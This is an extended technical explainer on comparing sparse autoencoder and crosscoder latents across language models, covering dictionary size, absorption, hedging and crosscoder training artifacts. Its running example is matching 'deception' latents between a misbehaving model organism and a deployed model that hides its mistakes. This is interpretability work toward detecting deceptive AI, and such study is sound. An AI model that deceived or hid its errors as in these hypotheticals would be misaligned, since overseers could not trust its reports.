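Suppose the researchers search for this latent in a second model and find nothing. Suppose also that SAEs of the second model would learn the feature 30% of the time if the model has it, and would never produce a match by accident. One failed search is then only about 1.4 times as likely if the second model lacks the feature as if it has it ($1/0.7$), which is almost no evidence that the feature is missing. Failed searches in five SAEs trained with separate seeds raise the ratio to about 6 ($1/0.7^5$). For a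 latent with a reappearance probability of 0.95, a single failed search gives a ratio of 20. Researchers who want to claim that a feature is missing from the second model should therefore measure how reliably its latent returns in the first model before searching.

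## How dictionary size changes what counts as one feature

Finding one model's refusal latent in another model's SAE is harder if the two dictionaries differ in size, because a larger dictionary usually divides concepts more finely, an effect called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE of the same model, they found three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

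*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". The paper doesn't count this splitting as a problem because both latents are easy to recognise, and it doesn't hinder someone who only wants to understand one model. It does hinder one-to-one matching, because a single "starts with L" latent in another dictionary can be paired with only one of them.

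### Moving latents from a large dictionary into a small one

A larger SAE might only divide a smaller one's concepts more finely, or it might also find concepts the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small's layer 8 residual stream, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They repeated the test on two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

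SAE stitching adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and tracks the reconstruction error. If adding a latent lowers the error, the latent has brought information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice, so the latent is called a reconstruction latent.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues use cosine similarity instead. A latent from the larger SAE counts as novel if its cosine with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. They add the novel latents first. Then they link each remaining latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that it resembles, and swap the old latents in each linked group for the new ones in a single step. They went from 768 latents to 1,536 and on to 12,288 this way, and both the additions and the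 swaps reduced the error on average.

In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) had no counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest SAE. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. Between SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart, so the difference in size probably explains most of the 43%.

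The 0.7 cut-off is also somewhat suspect, because Leask and colleagues chose it by inspecting how the GPT-2 latents behaved, and the same kind of inspection led them to 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues took the 0.7 cut-off from this work for their reappearance probabilities.

### Latents made of other latents

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, which is the opposite of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one to describe the blue square. The second SAE is sparser, so the training objective favours it, even though the model has only six features.

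To see whether real latents are combinations of this sort, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. They used the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, about four of which are active on each decoder vector. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words beginning with "E". When GPT-4o-mini was shown only the descriptions of a latent's pieces, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

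The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. This is decent evidence that a large dictionary contains combinations of what a small one represents separately. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2 itself, because the meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and a direction that can be written as a sum of others may still function as a single unit in the model.

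### Absorption, hedging and a wrong L0

Dictionary size changes how finely concepts are divided, and it can also make a latent's apparent meaning wrong. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent seems to detect tokens that start with "S", but it stays off for the word "short", which has its own latent. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Because "short" always starts with "S", the SAE can use one fewer active latent by putting some of the "starts with S" direction into the decoder vector for "short" and leaving the general latent off. Setting the "short" latent to zero hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other latent did. The effect vanished when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

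A "deception" latent could likewise stay off for insider trading because a narrower latent has absorbed that case. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the general latent's decoder vector remains correct, but the latent doesn't fire on the absorbed cases. Two models' deception latents could therefore have nearly identical decoder vectors and still fire on different texts if their SAEs absorbed different cases. Researchers would then find a match if they compared decoder vectors but might not if they compared activations.

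Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how an SAE with too few latents mixes parts of the missing features into the latents it has. Suppose an SAE has one latent and the model has two features at right angles, deception and fraud, each with strength one. Deception appears alone on 30% of tokens and with fraud on 10%, and fraud never appears without deception. If the latent points exactly along deception, the average squared error is 0.10, all from the missing fraud. If the latent contains 0.3 parts of fraud for each part of deception, the error falls to 0.07. Training therefore moves the latent away from the correct direction, and a sparsity penalty doesn't stop this because the tilted latent fires on the same tokens.

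Real SAEs behave similarly. The researchers added one latent to an SAE of Gemma 2 2B with 8,192 latents and continued training. The new latent learned to fire on links to CSS files, which set a web page's appearance. The existing latent that lost the most of this direction was one for the "rel" attribute, which such links use. Hedging occurred in every SAE across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, and was much worse at 4,096 and below. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, but they hedge more because those latents act as a very small dictionary.

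A badly chosen L0 can distort a dictionary of any size. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five features, two of them active on average, in which one feature tended to appear with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four all contained some of that feature. When it instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents contained a negative amount of it. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain some negative "Harry Potter".

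Reconstruction error doesn't reveal when too low an L0 has made an SAE mix features. In a larger toy model with a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the correct features, also held to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Too high an L0 also mixes features, but leaves many latents correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which decoder vectors overlap least, and conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. In comparisons between models, two dictionaries with different L0 values may fail to match because they mix different features into their deception latents, and two with the same low L0, trained on similar text, may match because they make the same mistake.

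### One deception latent against three

Suppose model A has a small dictionary with one latent for deception in general. Model B has a larger dictionary with three narrower latents, for lying to the user, for hiding information and for faking test results. Suppose also that both models represent deception in exactly the same way, and that the three narrow directions $\mathbf{u}_1$, $\mathbf{u}_2$ and $\mathbf{u}_3$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Model A's latent points along their sum, scaled to length one:

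$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{u}_2+\mathbf{u}_3}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{d},\mathbf{u}_i) = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{u}_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

None of the three pairs reaches 0.7. A researcher who compares latents one by one would falsely report a deception feature unique to model A and three features unique to model B.

If the three narrow latents are rare, equally common, and never active together, and model A's latent fires whenever one of them does, its activation correlation with each is also about 0.58.

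If a latent splits into $n$ equal parts at right angles, its cosine with each part is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a split into two just passes at 0.71 and a split into four gives 0.50. Splits of up to six parts would pass the cut-off of 0.4 that Leask and colleagues use for Gemma, but so would more accidental matches. Real splits are often less extreme than this example because the narrow latents tend to point in similar directions. If every pair of the three narrow latents had a cosine of at least 0.24, model A's latent would pass the 0.7 test with all three.

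Comparing groups of latents solves this example, since the scaled sum of model B's three latents has a cosine of exactly 1 with model A's, but someone has to know which latents to add. Stitching wouldn't find the group at a cut-off of 0.7, because it links latents only when they pass the cut-off as a pair. Its error test would also be misleading. On an activation equal to $\mathbf{u}_1$, model A's latent can represent only "deception", which leaves a squared error of 0.67. Adding the narrow latent reduces the error to 0.33, so that latent would count as novel, although model A's dictionary already had a coarser version of the concept.

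Differences in dictionary size can complicate published comparisons between models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores latents by how directly they take part in particular computations, such as directing a model's attention. A smaller share of latents passed in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 9B. However, the Llama dictionary had 32,768 latents and the Gemma dictionary had 16,384, and the paper notes that a larger dictionary could lower the pass rate even if the models did not differ. The larger dictionary might contain the same number of specialised latents among more latents in total, or it might split one strong signal across several weak latents.

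### Whether a large enough dictionary settles the matter

The evidence is divided on whether a sufficiently large dictionary would contain every feature of a model. If it would, the choice of dictionary size would depend only on the available computing power.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the features in larger dictionaries approach a fixed set. They prove that if each activation is a sparse sum of basic features, larger SAEs with the right sparsity recover more of these features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in their 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in every larger size they trained, up to 131,072.

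The theory also predicts that splitting is temporary. A broad latent may disappear as the dictionary grows, but it should return beside its narrower versions once there is room for all of them. In tests on three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and biological species), the two largest dictionaries recovered every level best, and in some cases a broad concept disappeared and later returned. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), however, argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. If so, a split is weak evidence about whether the network itself represents the broad concept.

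Even on the optimistic account, in which 70% of the latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary have a match in one with 131,072, the matches cover only about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the larger dictionary. Most latents in the larger dictionary can't have a distinct partner in the smaller one, because the smaller one has too few latents. Researchers comparing dictionaries of different sizes should therefore start from the smaller one, and should not treat the larger one's unmatched latents as differences between the models.

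Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, doubt that larger dictionaries will help. They study transcoders, which are like SAEs except that they learn to predict a feedforward layer's output from its input. They trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in the other run, by much the same encoder-and-decoder test that Paulo and Belrose used. Overlap between seeds falls with width in SAEs too, but this experiment carried the test to a million latents:

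| Transcoder latents | Stable latents | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% |

The last step made the dictionary four times as large but added only about 1,600 stable latents. The final count is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if each is counted twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. The match is partly coincidence, because fewer than half of the stable latents in the largest transcoder copy a single neuron, compared with more than three quarters in the smallest. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that just making transcoders wider won't produce many more consistent features, which were supposed to be the main advantage of transcoders over neurons.

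With a million latents, even a perfect copy of the model would share only about 2% of its latents with the original under this test. Longer training might reduce this instability. In 262,000-latent transcoders trained with TopK for 15,000 steps, many latents that didn't copy a neuron still pointed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48. The study covers only feedforward layers in models of at most 27 billion parameters.

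The extra latents also have some value. For about 76% of the two-word phrases tested, transcoders had latents that fired on that specific phrase, while single neurons almost never did.

### Choosing a size for a purpose

One response is that several dictionary sizes can be correct, and researchers should choose the one that suits their purpose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that does best on the task. When they used single latents to classify texts in eight datasets, the best size differed across datasets. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue more generally that researchers should state what a dictionary is for before choosing metrics. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are relevant concepts must omit or merge some, and one with more will have unused or duplicate latents. But the number of relevant concepts depends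 on how much detail the explanation needs.

For many uses of SAEs, it is enough to choose the dictionary size that works best for the task. For example, someone who wants a latent that flags insider trading can test latents from each dictionary size on labelled examples and keep the best one. It doesn't matter if a different size would have divided finance differently.

It is much less available to someone who claims that two models share a mechanism. That claim is about the models, but the worked example shows that the verdict can change with dictionary size while the models stay the same. Small dictionaries can also produce the opposite error, a false match. Suppose an organism lies only when a user asks it to, and a deployed model hides its own mistakes. Two small dictionaries might each have one broad "deception" latent, and these might match. Larger dictionaries would separate the two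 behaviours and show no match, so a researcher free to choose the size could get either answer.

A claim that two models share a feature could state its level of detail, for instance that both represent deception in general. That would be honest but may be too weak for the purpose. Two patients can both have an infection, but an antibiotic will help only the one whose infection is bacterial. If a researcher wants to know whether a fix for the model organism will work on the deployed model, the right level of detail is the one at which the fix acts. The researcher can legitimately choose a dictionary size on that basis, provided they do so before looking for matches. They also need to know what the fix changes inside the organism, which can't be learned from the dictionary alone.

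A match between two models' latents is better evidence of a shared mechanism if it holds across a range of dictionary sizes. If the models' deception latents correspond at dictionary sizes of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536, the match is unlikely to depend on how one dictionary happened to divide concepts into latents. A crosscoder avoids the problem of unequal dictionaries, but the researcher still has to choose its size.

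## False chat-only latents in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B

Even with a single dictionary for both models, researchers have to judge from each latent whether one or both models have the concept, and a crosscoder trained in the original way often misleads them.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors, one for each model. A latent counts as chat-only if its base vector is less than a fifth as long as its chat vector, which corresponds to a relative decoder norm above 0.9.

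The latents fell into three obvious clusters: a very large one shared by both models, and two model-specific ones of four to five thousand latents each. Lindsey and colleagues took the model-specific latents as signs of what Claude had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. For example, one latent specific to the base model fires on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. They presented the work as preliminary and said that most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable.

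Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a public crosscoder with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They also found three groups of latents, with about 225 specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. They did not know why these numbers were so uneven, but suggested the cause could be a peculiarity of Gemma or an artifact of their training setup.

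In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Minder and colleagues argue that the training loss produces much of this three-cluster pattern. The clean clusters are persuasive because a meaningless score would probably spread out smoothly, but the paper describes two ways an L1 penalty can make a concept look chat-only when the base model has it too.

### How the penalty removes a weaker copy

Complete Shrinkage happens when both models have a concept but the base model has it more weakly. Suppose that a refusal concept points in the same direction in both models, with strength $a$ in the chat model and $b$ in the base model whenever it is present, and that one latent fires on exactly the right tokens. The loss depends only on the latent's strength multiplied by its decoder lengths, so we can fix the strength at 1 and let $p$ and $q$ be the lengths of the chat and base vectors. On each token where the concept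 is present, the latent contributes

$$(a-p)^2 + (b-q)^2 + \lambda(p+q)$$

to the loss. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors and the last is the L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$. Since $p$ and $q$ appear in separate terms, we can minimise over each on its own. For the base vector, the derivative $-2(b-q)+\lambda$ is zero at $q = b-\lambda/2$, and a length cannot be negative, so

$$p = \max(0,\ a-\lambda/2), \qquad q = \max(0,\ b-\lambda/2)$$

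The penalty subtracts the same amount from each vector's length, stopping at zero. With $a = 4$, $b = 1.4$ and $\lambda = 3$, that amount is 1.5, so the chat vector has length 2.5 and the base vector has length zero. The score is exactly 1, although the base model has the concept at 35% of its strength in the chat model.

Keeping $a = 4$ and $\lambda = 3$ and varying the base model's strength shows how the penalty distorts the score:

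| Strength in the base model | Share of chat strength | Base vector length | Score with the L1 penalty | Score with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 100% | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 75% | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 1.8 | 45% | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 1.4 | 35% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Without the penalty, a concept would score above 0.9 only if its strength in the base model were below 20% of its strength in the chat model. The penalty raises that cutoff to 50%. It also gives every concept weaker than 1.5 a score of exactly 1, regardless of its strength in the base model, which helps explain why the chat-only cluster looks so tidy.

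Lindsey and colleagues could have avoided this distortion by treating the two decoder vectors as one long vector and penalising its length, $\sqrt{p^2+q^2}$. In the refusal example, this would shorten both vectors by the same proportion, to about 2.58 and 0.90, and the score would be the undistorted 0.83. They chose to penalise the sum of the two lengths, and suggested the other version for work where finding model-specific features doesn't matter. Minder and colleagues show that the sum pushes the shorter vector towards zero much faster, which makes model-specific latents easy to spot but also creates false ones.

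The chat model in Gemma 2 2B has larger activations overall, which shifts the scores towards the chat end. The larger activations may also cause more base vectors than chat vectors to fall below the cut-off, which would explain some of the imbalance Kissane and colleagues noticed.

The same error could occur when comparing a model organism with a deployed model, instead of a chat model with its base model. If the organism has a strong deception feature and the deployed model has a weaker version of it, an L1 crosscoder could make the feature appear to exist only in the organism. This difference in strength is particularly likely because researchers train an organism to show its misbehaviour reliably.

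### How one concept becomes two latents

In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder also represents the concept in the base model, but with other latents. In the simplest case, one latent has the refusal direction for the chat model and nothing for the base model, and a second latent has the reverse. If the two always fire together, they reconstruct both models' activations exactly as one shared latent would.

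The L1 penalty is the same for both solutions. If the shared latent fires with strength $\alpha$ and has two decoder vectors of length 1, its penalty is $\lambda\alpha(1+1)$. The chat-only latent's penalty is $\lambda\alpha(1+0)$ and the base-only latent's is $\lambda\alpha(0+1)$, which add up to the same total. A researcher who finds the chat-only latent would conclude that chat training had created a refusal concept.

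The case is more realistic if the two models use the concept on different but overlapping texts. Suppose that out of 100 tokens, both models have refusal active on 60, only the chat model on 30, and only the base model on 10. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn three latents, one for each group of tokens. But it can also learn two, a "chat-only" latent that fires on 90 tokens and a "base-only" latent that fires on 70. If all strengths and non-zero decoder lengths are 1, the costs are:

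| Solution | L1 penalty, in units of $\lambda$ | Active latents, summed over the 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only latents | 60 × 2 + 30 + 10 = 160 | 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only latents | 90 + 70 = 160 | 90 + 70 = 160 |

The two solutions have the same loss, but the second needs one latent fewer, which leaves room in the dictionary for something else. L1 training may therefore favor this second, misleading solution, in which the "chat-only" latent is truly chat-only on 30 of the 90 tokens where it fires.

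BatchTopK favours the three-latent solution because it limits the number of active latents, and the misleading solution uses 160 where the three-latent solution uses 100. On a token where both models have the concept, the three-latent solution activates one shared latent, while the misleading solution activates two latents. BatchTopK also has no term that pulls decoder vectors towards zero, so in the shrinkage example the base vector could keep its full length of 1.4. The latent would then score 0.83 and not count as chat-only.

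The BatchTopK rule has its own bias, towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 on each model, while a model-specific latent reduces it by 1.0 on one model and by nothing on the other. The rule selects the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2. To remove this bias, they tried choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them suffered from decoupling, and the number of genuine ones didn't increase. A BatchTopK crosscoder is therefore less likely to show a false difference between two models, but more likely to miss a real one that contributes little to the reconstruction.

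### Latent Scaling

To find out how often the two artifacts occur in practice, Minder and colleagues needed a test that does not depend on the base decoder vector. Their test, Latent Scaling, takes the latent's chat decoder vector and asks how much of it is present in the base model's activations when the latent fires. Formally, it multiplies the latent's contribution to the chat reconstruction by a number $\beta$ and picks the value that leaves the smallest total squared distance to the base activations:

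$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_i)\cdot\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\big)}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The solution is an ordinary least-squares slope, so it needs no training. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally.

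In the shrinkage example, the chat decoder vector has a length of 2.5 and the latent fires with strength 1. The best multiplier is $4/2.5 = 1.6$ for the chat model and $1.4/2.5 = 0.56$ for the base model, so $\nu$ is 0.35. This is the true ratio of base strength to chat strength, which the decoder norms did not reflect.

The ratio also depends on how often the concept is present. If a latent is simply on or off, and the concept has strength $\alpha$ wherever it occurs, then for a decoder vector of length 1

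$$\beta = \alpha\cdot P(\text{concept present in the activations}\mid\text{latent active})$$

A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model represents the concept at half strength on every token, or at full strength on half of them.

A high $\nu$ shows that a chat-only label is false but not which artifact caused it. To identify the artifact, Minder and colleagues fit the latent to two other targets. For the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$, the target is what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the other latents' contributions. They don't subtract the tested latent's own contribution, because it would then be missing from the chat model's remainder. For the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$, the target is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model's activation.

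Complete Shrinkage raises the error ratio. In the example, no other latent covers refusal, so the base model's remainder contains all 1.4 units of it and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is 0.35. The base reconstruction contains none of it, so $\nu^r$ is 0. Latent Decoupling raises the reconstruction ratio. In the 100-token example, the chat-only latent fires on 90 tokens. The base reconstruction contains refusal on 60 of those because of the twin latent, so $\nu^r$ is 60/90, or 0.67. If we ignore shrinkage, the remainder contains no refusal and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is 0.

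Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if $\nu^r$ is below 0.5 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2. The cut-offs can't be zero, because with superposition even a genuine chat-specific direction overlaps slightly with unrelated features in the base model. But some latents for partly shared concepts also meet these cut-offs. A latent would pass if the base model had its concept at 15% strength throughout, or if a twin latent covered 40 of the 90 tokens.

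Latent Scaling also measures the concept only along the chat model's direction. If the base model represented refusal in a very different direction, both ratios could be near zero and the latent would wrongly appear chat-specific. This is a moderate concern for a model and its fine-tuned version. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 90% of the shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% did. The concern is much greater for a model organism and a deployed model with separate origins, because their directions need not correspond.

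### What the test found in Gemma

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in both Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They gave each crosscoder 73,728 latents and trained it on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat. They tuned both to an L0 of about 100 so that a difference in sparsity could not explain the results. They then computed the two ratios on 50 million tokens.

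Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents are false. Based on decoder norms alone, it has 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only latents and 53,569 shared ones, while the BatchTopK crosscoder has 134, 5 and 62,373. The ratio was above 0.6 for 2,132 (67%) of the L1 chat-only latents, compared with 1 of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The reconstruction ratios of the L1 chat-only latents overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, which points to decoupling, and some of their error ratios reached about 0.5, which points to shrinkage.

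The two groups of latents differ greatly in size, so Minder and colleagues also compared how many latents in each crosscoder pass the test at a range of cut-offs. With a cut-off of 0.2 for both ratios, the BatchTopK crosscoder has 301 such latents and the L1 crosscoder has 13. At 0.4, the counts are 979 and 201. The BatchTopK crosscoder therefore has more genuine chat-only latents as well as fewer false ones. It also reconstructs the activations slightly more accurately, capturing about 88% of their variance, compared with about 84% for the L1 crosscoder. The decoder norm labels only 134 of its latents chat-only, less than half the 301 that pass at the 0.2 cut-off. The norm is a conservative measure in a BatchTopK crosscoder, so a researcher who relies on it alone would miss many of the latents that Latent Scaling finds.

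The L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of twin latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Minder and colleagues found that some twins were often strongly active on the same tokens, as decoupling predicts. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never fired together, so the two models seem to represent some concepts identically but use them on different texts. The pairs can account for only about 5% of the 2,132 false latents. In most cases of decoupling, the base side must be a combination of several latents, which is much harder to notice than a single twin.

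Minder and colleagues found the same artifacts in the replication crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had published. Using their own cut-off, they identified 265 chat-only latents in it. About 18% of these had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents. The error ratios were even higher than in the larger L1 crosscoder, so shrinkage seems to be the bigger problem in the replication. Kissane and colleagues also formatted their chat data without Gemma's official chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies, because the template often broke the base model. The missing template and the smaller dictionary may explain why the replication had so few chat-only latents.

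Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models, two of them fine-tuned for a narrower purpose than general chat:

| Models compared | L1: latents only in the fine-tuned model | Of these, false | BatchTopK: latents only in the fine-tuned model | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
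| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | none |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | none |

The last two rows are the closest to research on model organisms, which are often made by fine-tuning a chat model on narrow data. In both, almost every latent that the L1 crosscoder attributes to fine-tuning is false. The BatchTopK crosscoder attributes none to fine-tuning. In the medical pair, 13 of its latents had both ratios below 0.2, but none reached the norm cut-off of 0.9. The lack of attributed latents is hard to interpret because fine-tuning may have added very little, or the bias towards shared latents may have kept small additions out of the dictionary.

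The false latents may also explain why people found model-specific latents hard to understand. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, had reported that features exclusive to one model fire more often than others and tend to mix several meanings. Minder and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent and then use it to pick out the texts on which the latent fires. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored worst on this test. Those least affected scored about as well as the BatchTopK latents, whose scores were similar throughout. Latents in the L1 crosscoder that fire more often also tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The simple derivation above does not predict this, because in it each token on which a concept occurs adds the same error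 and penalty, however common the concept is.

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder mostly represent concepts one would expect from chat training. One fires when the user states something false. Another fires on questions about the model's own experiences, and responds far more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". Several concern refusal. Of these, a latent for harmful instructions fires on a request to build a bomb but not on an insult to French people, while a latent for stereotypes fires on the insult but not on the bomb request.

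Minder and colleagues tested these two refusal latents by adding each one's chat decoder vector to the chat model's activations on the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions latent, the model said it could not explain how to make cheese at home because of the safety precautions involved. With the stereotype latent, which worked best at five times its maximum strength, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. Both times it still went on to discuss cheese-making. This is good evidence that the latents influence refusal and that there is more than one refusal mechanism to match, but it doesn't show that the base model lacks the concepts. The harmful-instructions latent has a reconstruction ratio of 0.22, which is well under the cut-off but not zero.

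### Testing the latents by patching

If the chat-specific latents capture what chat training added, then adding them to the base model's activations should make it behave more like the chat model. Minder and colleagues tested this by patching, which means replacing activations inside a running model. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents $S$ using their chat decoder vectors, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model:

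$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{hybrid}} = \sum_{j\in S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$$

They then compared this hybrid's predictions of the next token with those of the untouched chat model.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the hybrid's distribution $p$ and the chat model's distribution $q$ it is

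$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" a probability of 0.2, and the hybrid gives each 0.5. The divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.22. If the two agreed exactly, it would be zero. A useful set of latents should bring the divergence down from the level reached with the base activation alone.

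The test used 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model. The base and chat models differ most at the start of a reply, where the divergence was more than three times as high as over the whole reply, so Minder and colleagues also reported results for the second to tenth tokens. They first replaced the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction, keeping only the base model's reconstruction error. This reduced the divergence by 59% over full replies and by 78% over the early tokens, with almost no difference between the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. Both dictionaries therefore contain about the same amount of chat behaviour, and the remaining question is whether the scores identify the latents that carry it.

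To compare the scores fairly, researchers took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the same number from the BatchTopK crosscoder, choosing those with the highest norm scores. They ranked each group and patched in the top and bottom halves separately. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half by norm score reduced the divergence on the early tokens by 50%, and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half by norm score reduced it no more than the bottom half, and sometimes less. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but ranking by norm score did not separate them from the false ones.

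Each half contains 1,588 latents, but only 134 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder count as chat-only. The 50% result therefore supports using the norm score to rank latents, but it does not show how much of the chat model's behaviour those 134 latents account for.

Much of the effect may also come from a few positions in the text. About 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents fire mainly on chat-template tokens. When Minder and colleagues used the real chat activation on those tokens and the base activation everywhere else, the divergence fell as much as it did with the best half of the latents, or slightly more. This replacement doesn't use the crosscoder, so a good patching score is only partial evidence that the crosscoder has found the right concepts.

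In another test, Minder and colleagues kept the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and added the chat model's error, meaning everything in the chat activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Over full replies, this brought the output slightly closer to the chat model than the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activation did. Over the early tokens, it did less than half as well. So the crosscoder captures much of how the chat model starts its replies, but it misses at least as much of what happens later as it captures. A feature that a researcher can't find among the chat-only latents may still be in the error.

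### A new concept or an old one in new places

Minder and colleagues note that their main analysis covers only the middle layer of one small model. The smaller comparisons in the table above extend to a model with 8 billion parameters. They also note that they did not examine how dictionary size and sparsity affect the results, and that they looked little at base-only and shared latents. They question whether a crosscoder is necessary, since Latent Scaling might find chat-specific latents just as well in other kinds of sparse dictionary.

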